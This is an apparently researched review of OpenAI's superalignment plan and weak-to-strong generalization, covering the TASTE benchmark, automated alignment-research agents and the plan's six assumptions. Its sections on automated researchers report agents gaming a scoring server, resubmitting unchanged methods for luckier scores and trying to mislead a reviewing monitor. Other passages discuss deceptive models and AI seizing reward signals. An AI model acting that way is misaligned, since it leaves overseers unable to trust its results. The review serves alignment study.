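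In his talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels by the help people need to judge them:

| Level | Who can judge the work reliably |
|---|---|
| 1 | People alone |
| 2 | People with an assistant trained on level 1 tasks |
| 3 | People with an assistant trained on level 2 tasks |

Writing a large program might be a level 2 task, because people can check each bug that an assistant reports. It is hard to know which level a task belongs to, however, and the AI may be better at this than its supervisors. It may then behave well only on the tasks it knows they can judge. Leike expected evaluation to get worse at higher levels and gave economic policy as an example of something people may not know how to judge. He accepted that some tasks fall outside the levels, but hoped that research within the levels would produce methods for the rest.

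With this change, the method can succeed even if some tasks are too hard to judge, but it fails if alignment research is one of them.

### Whether anyone can judge alignment research

Leike's main evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once gave the same papers to two separate committees. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, by his estimate, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours reviewing it. Yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject, and 94 percent of the time about the papers good enough for a featured presentation. He conceded that this doesn't prove anything about alignment research. But he said that if NeurIPS papers were much harder to judge than to write, and reviewers agreed no better than chance, people should take that as evidence that alignment research is hard to automate.

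Much of the 77 percent agreement could be due to chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5 percent of them on average, because each would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

Leike added that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would also be in trouble, since nobody could convince anyone else of a good idea. In the discussion of Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Wei Dai replied that people were more likely to be convinced too easily by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. Another commenter pointed out that a person's proposal may contain honest mistakes but is unlikely to result from a search for whatever looks safe.

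A third version of the argument used numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible texts of a certain length would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and 2^100 of those are correct. An AI that merely finds a promising text has a 1 in 2^100 chance of finding a correct one. Christiano objected that, by the same calculation, proposals written by people would almost never be correct either. He thought that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but that doing good work soon becomes easier in a long one with well-informed critics. Overall, he placed alignment "somewhere in the middle" between mathematics, where checking an answer is far easier than producing it, and fields that rest on complicated judgments.

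Leike distinguished two versions of his claim in the same thread. The strong version is that people without help can recognize bad alignment proposals, or at least never accept one. He thought this was probably false. The weak version is that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them, and he was fairly optimistic about that. He was less hopeful about any work that requires progress in philosophy, where judging may not always be easier than producing. A charismatic AI could write a manifesto that is persuasive and very difficult to refute.

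### TASTE

The first benchmark for judging safety research came out in August 2026. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recruited ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, with whom they had not spoken:

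| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Judgments agreed clearly more often than chance only when they were made after a discussion and with strong confidence, and such judgments made up fewer than one in five. Before discussion, agreement was close to chance, the level Leike had mentioned four years earlier, and this time the judgments were about safety research.

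The comparison isn't exact. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and read plans without results. Opus 4.6 had already filtered out its weaker proposals, so the remaining ones differed less in quality. Agreement rose from 68 to 83 percent when the confident researcher had scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart, but there were only 18 such pairs. Researchers can apparently recognize large differences in quality but not small ones.

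Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 such clear pairs. They estimated that other researchers would pick the labeled winner 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time with the most reasoning effort and 48 percent with the least. Most other models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points. One weakness was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it had been written for, although the instructions told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent.

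Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on agreement with researchers, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

In the comments on a post about *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers had talked to one another while the models had not. A member of the team accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader thought both sides had too little time and information to form a considered opinion.

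The 77 percent figure comes from hand-picked pairs, so it does not measure how well people judge safety research in general. The recorded discussions are more informative about Leike's principle. About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work, and an AI critic could help with all of these by pointing out the problem. Another 44 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in those cases a critic has no error to show the reviewer.

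### Judging plans or results

In the 2023 discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, Christiano agreed with most of Leike's essay but thought it counted some expected successes as good news and left out the matching failures. His one "potential substantive disagreement" was about what people should judge. Leike, as Christiano understood him, would let AI systems carry out experiments and have people judge the results, much as a manager judges an employee's work. Christiano preferred that people judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out.

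If supervisors judge an AI's plans without using the results, they waste some of its ability, because the AI will learn things about the effects of its actions that they don't know. If they reward results instead, the AI can earn the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors, computers or reward signal that determine its score. Christiano did not consider either problem serious in 2023. He expected the danger from rewarding results to become large eventually, though perhaps only after AI systems had done a great deal of useful research.

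He quoted Leike's question about code that must be reviewed before anyone runs it, and said he could not tell what Leike thought about relying on real-world results. He wrote that if Leike was unsure, the two might not disagree.

In the same discussion, Leike said he thought that supervising every step of an AI's work would make the AI less competitive and take much more human time, though neither had to be a serious problem for alignment research. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to report every problem they know of in another system's output. The question for him was whether a smart agent could sneak malicious code past a motivated human supervisor with an equally smart AI assistant. The critic experiments of 2022 and 2024 did not test this, because the deliberate flaws came from people, not from a model as capable as the critic.

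## Weak-to-strong training: whether the strong model copies its supervisor's errors

Weak-to-strong training works only if the strong model learns the task without learning its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model (the student) to reproduce a weak model's labels. A student that did so perfectly would repeat all of its supervisor's errors, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0. The team hoped that the student would more easily use what it already knew than learn the weak model's particular pattern of mistakes.

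### Language questions, chess puzzles and ratings

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. In the main comparison, the supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the student was GPT-4. The team held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing its methods, which makes it less likely that the methods were simply tuned to the test.

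There were three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to name the best next move. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
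|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | The confidence loss (explained below) |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across small gaps | PGR falls | Training models of intermediate size along the way |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the ratings |

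Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination. On some chess puzzles with very weak supervisors, however, training on the supervisor's labels made the student worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

Reward modeling matters most for current practice because RLHF depends on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They measured only how accurately the reward model predicted ratings, and did not train another model against it. Such training usually makes a reward model's errors more harmful, so their result probably looks better than it should.

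### Letting the student disagree

The best method for the language tasks was the auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary training, the student's target for each question is the probability that the supervisor gave. The confidence loss mixes this with the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being correct, while the student gives it 80 percent. The student's answer rounds to 1 (yes), so with α = 0.75 the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain training would pull the student down toward 0.3, but this target keeps it close to its own estimate. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor's labels.

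With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students improved mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

The method also strengthens the student's own mistakes, so it helps only if the student is already right more often than its supervisor. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. It needs a cutoff for rounding the student's answers to yes or no, which Burns and colleagues set so that half the answers in each batch counted as yes. That requires knowing roughly how many answers should be yes, and it is practical only for questions with few possible answers. They offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

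### What happens when copying is easy

Burns and colleagues named two disanalogies that could make their results too favorable, one of which they called imitation saliency. A future model that has read most of what people have written may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their errors. If trained on human labels, it might simply predict the labeler's answers. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's mistakes.

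The main experiments gave mixed evidence about copying. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first, then got worse during the first pass through the training data, because they were starting to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. However, larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones. This improved the results, but it is also a reason to doubt that the results carry over to models that predict people well.

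The team tested how much the kind of error matters in a simplified setup where the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the labels contained the same number of errors but the errors were random, the student was far more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and the task does. A supervisor's error rate alone therefore doesn't predict how well its student will do.

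In the most extreme test, the team added the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's label by copying it from the question.

| | Average PGR, plain training | Average PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |
| Questions that include the supervisor's answer | 0.002 (± 0.003) | 0.046 (± 0.108) |

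The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The test confirms that weak-to-strong generalization fails when copying is trivial. Real supervisors won't write their mistakes into the question, so a superhuman model would have to predict those mistakes to copy them, and nobody knows how well it could. The students also had no aims of their own, so the tests do not cover a strong model that deliberately exploits its supervisor's weaknesses.

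### Knowledge that the student never read

The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably already read questions like those in the language tasks. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The students were two newer models trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They trained a simple classifier on each student's internal representations of 40,000 images that AlexNet had labeled, and tested it on 10,000 others.

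| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Same student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

For the ResNet-50 student, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 63.7 − 56.6 = 7.1 points. The student recovered 60.7 − 56.6 = 4.1 points, so its PGR is 4.1 ÷ 7.1 = 0.58. The ViT-B/8 student was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because it recovered 7.6 points of a much larger gap of 18.3.

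The image result shows that a student can outperform its supervisor on a task for which it has never seen an answer. It is weaker evidence about superhuman abilities, because people can recognize the categories in a picture.

In another experiment, the team trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. People can label easy cases much more reliably than hard ones, but this result suggests that training on easy cases alone may not improve performance on hard ones, even if every label is correct. Large models did better on the language tasks, where training on easy examples often carried over to harder ones.

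### Replications and reward models

Burns and colleagues ended by suggesting experiments: having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, moving on to tasks where the model writes its own answer, and using reinforcement learning to train a model against the learned reward. They also wanted to know why reward modeling had gone so much worse than the language tasks, and whether anyone could estimate a student's errors without having the correct answers.

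EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, replicated the basic effect in language experiments with a small Qwen model as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 result, since the original team also found little benefit for models of this size.

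EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as training a fresh student on the first student's answers or dropping labels that looked wrong, but none helped consistently. The group suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also noted that even a student that generalizes in the right direction needs checking, which requires "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision".

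In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models on a weak model's judgments of which answer was more helpful or more harmless. They then tested the students on other datasets about the same quality, with different prompts and raters. On the original dataset, the students often came close to students trained on correct labels, but they were much less reliable on the others. One Qwen student gained 1.48 points over its supervisor on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but only 0.52 points on another.

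Their results also reveal a weakness of PGR. With the confidence loss, another student had a PGR of about 15 on its own dataset, although 1 is supposed to be the ideal. On a different harmlessness dataset, its net gain over its supervisor was −0.39 points. A PGR this large can arise when the supervisor already scores almost as high as the ceiling. If a supervisor scored 70.0 percent, the ceiling 70.1 percent and the student 71.5 percent, the student's 1.5-point gain would give a PGR of 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15.

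Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student toward features specific to one dataset. They added a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before this training. Burns and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2023 that bringing out a concept the model already has should not require changing the model much. The penalty gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, though a student trained on one helpfulness dataset still did worse than its supervisor on another. The study used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a range much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

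### Human supervisors and noisy rewards

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, addressed several of the requests at once. Small models wrote out example answers to school mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions, and larger models trained on those examples became more accurate than the small ones. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore isn't limited to yes-or-no questions.

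The team then tried to improve the students further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of RLHF that trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. When the small models also made the comparisons, DPO gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the students worse. A weak limit on how much DPO may change a student lets the student exploit errors in the comparisons, but a strong limit stops it from unlearning the errors it has already copied.

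As an alternative, Ye and colleagues used the comparisons to repair the training examples:

1. Split the examples in two and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see.
3. Ask the weak supervisor whether the old or the new answer is better, and replace the old one if the new one wins.
4. Train a fresh model on the corrected examples and repeat.

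This worked better than DPO in all four settings with small models as supervisors. It depends on the supervisor choosing the better answer more than half the time. Without the supervisor's comparisons, replacing old answers with new ones made the results worse.

In the next experiment, people took the place of the small models, and the student was Llama 3 70B. Online workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest in nature that is missing from maps. The student's own answer was correct, and another worker chose it to replace the wrong one. As before, repairing the examples worked better than DPO.

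The human study still differs considerably from what Burns and colleagues had asked for. The workers were hurried but able to follow the instructions, and Ye and colleagues noted that comparing two answers seemed fairly easy even under time pressure. Ye and colleagues' DPO results may also not apply to RLHF with a separate reward model. Kenton and colleagues came closer to the requested test of reinforcement learning with an experiment in which a model learned to exploit the weaker judge that rewarded it.

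Pavel Izmailov, who co-led the 2023 paper, has since studied reinforcement learning with poor rewards in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Qwen and Llama models with very few problems, with wrong answer labels, or with rewards based on the model's own output. Success depended mostly on what the model had learned before this training. After training on eight mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining gained 29.7 points on a standard test, while a larger Llama model gained 10.8. The Llama model earned nearly the maximum reward after 55 training steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model, because it was memorizing answers. The Llama model's reasoning often did not support its answer.

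The Qwen models did worse on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training text. This fits the worry about pretraining leakage, because weak supervision worked best where the model had already trained on a lot of text about the subject. However, after the team gave a Llama model more mathematical text and then examples of worked reasoning, it succeeded in all three settings where it had failed before. The study isn't a direct test of weak-to-strong training, since no weaker model supplied the labels. It also varied how many labels were wrong, while the 2023 experiments had shown that the pattern of errors matters too.

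### When theory predicts a gain

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proposed a theoretical framework that predicts a student's gain over its supervisor from the student's misfit, which is how far its answers still differ from the supervisor's labels after training. A student that copies perfectly has no misfit and therefore no gain, as in the test where the question contained the supervisor's answer.

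Misfit can be measured without correct answers, which partly addresses the 2023 team's question about estimating errors. Charikar and colleagues suggest using it to choose among possible supervisors. But a student may also disagree with its supervisor because it is confused. The theory excludes that case by assuming that the student can represent the right answer, an assumption that would be hard to confirm on a task people can't judge.

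Other theoretical work helps explain why gains are often partial. According to the summary in *Trust Functions* (2026), a student can correct its supervisor's errors only if the structure of the data allows it, and it may miss aspects of the task that the supervisor cannot represent. As a remedy, *Trust Functions* proposes training a small model on correctly labeled examples to judge when the weak supervisor's label is reliable, then training the student only on the labels it predicts are reliable. Across several domains, the student did almost as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

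In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a simpler filter that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate. The newer filter does better, but it needs people to supply correct answers to a related set of questions. It therefore suits cases where people can judge some tasks reliably and want to extend their supervision to similar ones.

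Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, improved the supervisor instead of the filter. They trained several weak models one after another on correct answers to easy questions, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong, and had them label hard questions together. This better supervision improved the strong student by up to 3.2 percent on familiar kinds of questions and by about 2.4 percent on harder ones. These gains are modest, and the method needs a supply of correct answers.

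### AI agents looking for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used AI agents to search for better methods. Two of its five authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on the 2023 paper. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results on a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

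Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The 2023 team had recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this kind of task.

The agents could submit their predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so part of that 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Some exploited the server directly, for instance by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to learn the correct answer. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it worked. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found but had not foreseen any of these tricks.

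Tests on new material are more informative. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human result on coding. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new task but not change the method itself.

The results did not carry over to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the one method the team tried gained half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. That method compares the supervisor's labels with the strong model's own preferences and corrects the labels that look wrong. Sonnet 4's preferences, as the team measured them, were too weak to correct many labels. The team attributed this to its simple way of eliciting them. Anthropic's public announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls this the agents' most effective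 method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best.

Wen and colleagues concluded that agents can already automate research when a single number measures success, and that the hard part will increasingly be designing tests that agents cannot game. Anthropic added that the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists, since most alignment problems have no such measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has since applied the same approach to ten other problems with public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy.

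Anthropic also hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could train agents to evaluate research whose quality is hard to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, whose authors include Geoffrey Irving, is more pessimistic about such research, because people may not notice the mistakes in it. It recommends testing training signals on research problems solved too recently for the model to have read the solutions, so that researchers can check the model's answers and the model can't simply recall them.

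## The superalignment plan: its listed assumptions and its deadline

Burns and colleagues developed weak-to-strong training as part of a larger plan that OpenAI announced on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI also announced a new team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. The team gave itself four years, until July 2027, to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it do most of the work, aligning more capable systems in stages.

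The team first had to align the automated researcher, and planned to train it on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, using help from other AI systems and generalization from easier tasks. The team would then search the model automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internal processes. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them.

One footnote to the announcement warns that models might not generalize well once in use, or might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. Another says that success includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Few conditions for success or failure in this literature have both a deadline and a way to tell whether they have been met.

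The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise to give the project 20 percent of its computing power. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A later Fortune article (2024) reported that by August, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, had left too. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, where Kirchner also works, and much of the later evidence about the plan comes from that company.

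### What automated researchers can do

Anthropic's agents have moved on from weak-to-strong training to other alignment problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set them to work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception, inventing facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, the process was as follows:

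1. Four agents survey earlier research.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result.
5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

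The score is the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33 percent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fixing the fault on only some of the tests.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team picked for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

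Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and in eight they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals.

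One experiment came close to the 2023 plan. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the early version had already received some training on alignment data, and the audits behind the scores covered only the same ten faults.

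### Six assumptions

Burns and colleagues drew up their six assumptions for this plan and took none of them for granted. They promised to reassess the list over time, but OpenAI disbanded the team five months after the paper came out. They did not say what would refute each assumption, so the right-hand column lists a suggested observation that would.

| Assumption | What would count against it |
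|---|---|
| Base models are not deceptive | A model trained only to predict text turns out to pursue goals of its own |
| Elicited concepts survive optimization, or do not need to | A model trained to satisfy an elicited concept scores higher and higher while behaving worse |
| The concepts that matter are natural to the model | A very capable model's idea of honesty differs from the one people would endorse |
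| Takeoff is gradual | Models far exceed human ability before anyone has used slightly superhuman ones to finish the research |
| Moderately superhuman models are enough | Models that people can still supervise cannot solve the problem |
| Nobody has to solve human values first | A research model causes a catastrophe because its builders had not settled what people value |

### Deception in base models

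A base model is trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or complete tasks. Burns and colleagues assumed that such a model would be very capable but would have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to pretend to be aligned. If so, people could safely bring out its abilities and use them to build an aligned model.

The evidence since 2023 favors this assumption. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe from this stage of training alone at 5 to 10 percent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he lowered it to 1 to 5 percent because base models had remained predictors even as they grew much larger, as he and his coauthors had predicted in early 2023. Both figures are his own judgment, not measurements.

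The assumption is less reassuring than it used to be, because developers now put base models through much more reinforcement learning. Hubinger is most worried about this stage, especially training on long tasks such as running a business, where a model earns more reward by gathering resources and influence. In 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would end in catastrophe. In late 2025 he wrote that it was still the most worrying possibility and that developers had done too little training on long tasks to test it.

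### Concepts that people want to elicit

Burns and colleagues wanted to elicit concepts such as whether a statement is true and whether code contains a backdoor. Ideally, developers could turn an elicited concept into a reward model and safely train another model against it. If the concept was not robust enough for that, people might still consult it by hand, as an oracle, while looking for a better method. Under the assumption, elicited concepts therefore may not need to survive optimization.

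No weak-to-strong experiment described here trained a second model against an elicited concept, so there is no direct evidence that such a concept would survive that training. Related results are mixed. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weaker judge, its accuracy eventually fell, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Chen and colleagues found a general improvement when they optimized against several benchmarks, but not when they optimized against only one. They did not test whether the improvement lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

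The evidence is better that a little optimization can be enough, at least for current models. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Llama 2-Chat's developers collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons. A model that learns to behave well from so few examples probably already had the relevant concepts.

The effects of pretraining on human text also support the assumption that the concepts are natural to the model. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in 2019 leading researchers still debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Pretraining has since given models at least a working understanding of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, told Transformer that the result "understands human values fairly innately now". But a model can understand a value without acting on it, and weak-to-strong training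 is supposed to get it to act on the values it understands.

The assumption also can't be checked today, because it requires that a superhuman model extend a concept such as honesty in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. In the discussion of Hubinger's post, researchers disagreed sharply about a similar question, and no experiment bears on who is right. Hubinger wrote that if he imagined Claude 3 Opus and an average person each thinking their values through under ideal conditions, he would find it hard to choose between the results and would probably pick Claude's. One critic replied that Claude had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching the person. Hubinger conceded that the answer depends on how one imagines the process, and said his main point was that the good behavior of current models should not persuade people that alignment will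 be easy.

### Whether takeoff is gradual

Burns and colleagues assumed that somewhat superhuman models would exist long enough for people to finish solving alignment with their help. This requires that progress not speed up too much in that period. The strongest evidence against this assumption comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but uses the free model access they provide.

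METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed some 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026) summarizes the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

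The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

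Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching in 2021 and now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated what the finding implies for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of it and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).
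2. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much work, because the effect of extra work grows only with its square root.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the required speed-up keeps growing.

Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she stresses that this figure is very uncertain. She notes that staff estimate about 12 times. If faster research keeps speeding up further research, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. On November 10, Anthropic said in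 an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Faster progress does not by itself refute the assumption, because automated researchers can also speed up alignment work. The assumption depends on which speeds up more, and Chen and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to speed up. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and testing a remedy would then take many long runs. Burns and colleagues did not say how long the period between somewhat superhuman models and superintelligence has to be. The assumption looks weaker than it did in 2023, but nobody can say whether it has failed.

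### How superhuman the first useful models are

Burns and colleagues assumed that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman, for example with a gap of at most four orders of magnitude of "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms). They still expected the first such model to be superhuman in important ways, so ordinary human ratings would not be enough to align it.

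Useful automated researchers arrived earlier than that. Leike wrote in January 2026 that models were not really superhuman yet and that people could still read and understand their work. Later that year, Anthropic's agents did better than experienced researchers' proposals on measurable faults. If each generation also helps to align the next, the gaps between them can be small, as between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

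However, these agents have not shown that they can solve alignment. They have succeeded only on problems with a score, and on *TASTE*, which asks models to judge research proposals, most models chose little better than chance. Nobody has measured the gap in effective compute between people and a given model, so the figure of four orders of magnitude can't be checked against a real case of human supervision.

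### Leaving human values for later

The remaining assumption is that people can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid a catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions, such as how to combine the values of different people. No superhuman research model exists, so there is no direct evidence for or against this. Current models are useful researchers even though these questions remain unsettled. That fits the assumption but tests it only at a level where people can still catch serious mistakes.

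The assumption also covers only the first stage. The automated researcher will eventually have to align a superintelligence, and someone must then decide whose values it should follow. Leike had already said in 2022 that he was less hopeful about work that requires progress in philosophy.

### The usefulness test

In a separate appendix, Burns and colleagues wrote that if their findings were never useful with existing models, that would be evidence that they were "not on the right track". As a practical milestone, they suggested aligning GPT-4 on instruction-following tasks with only GPT-3-level supervision. Success would have made alignment training simpler and cheaper, because it would no longer have needed people.

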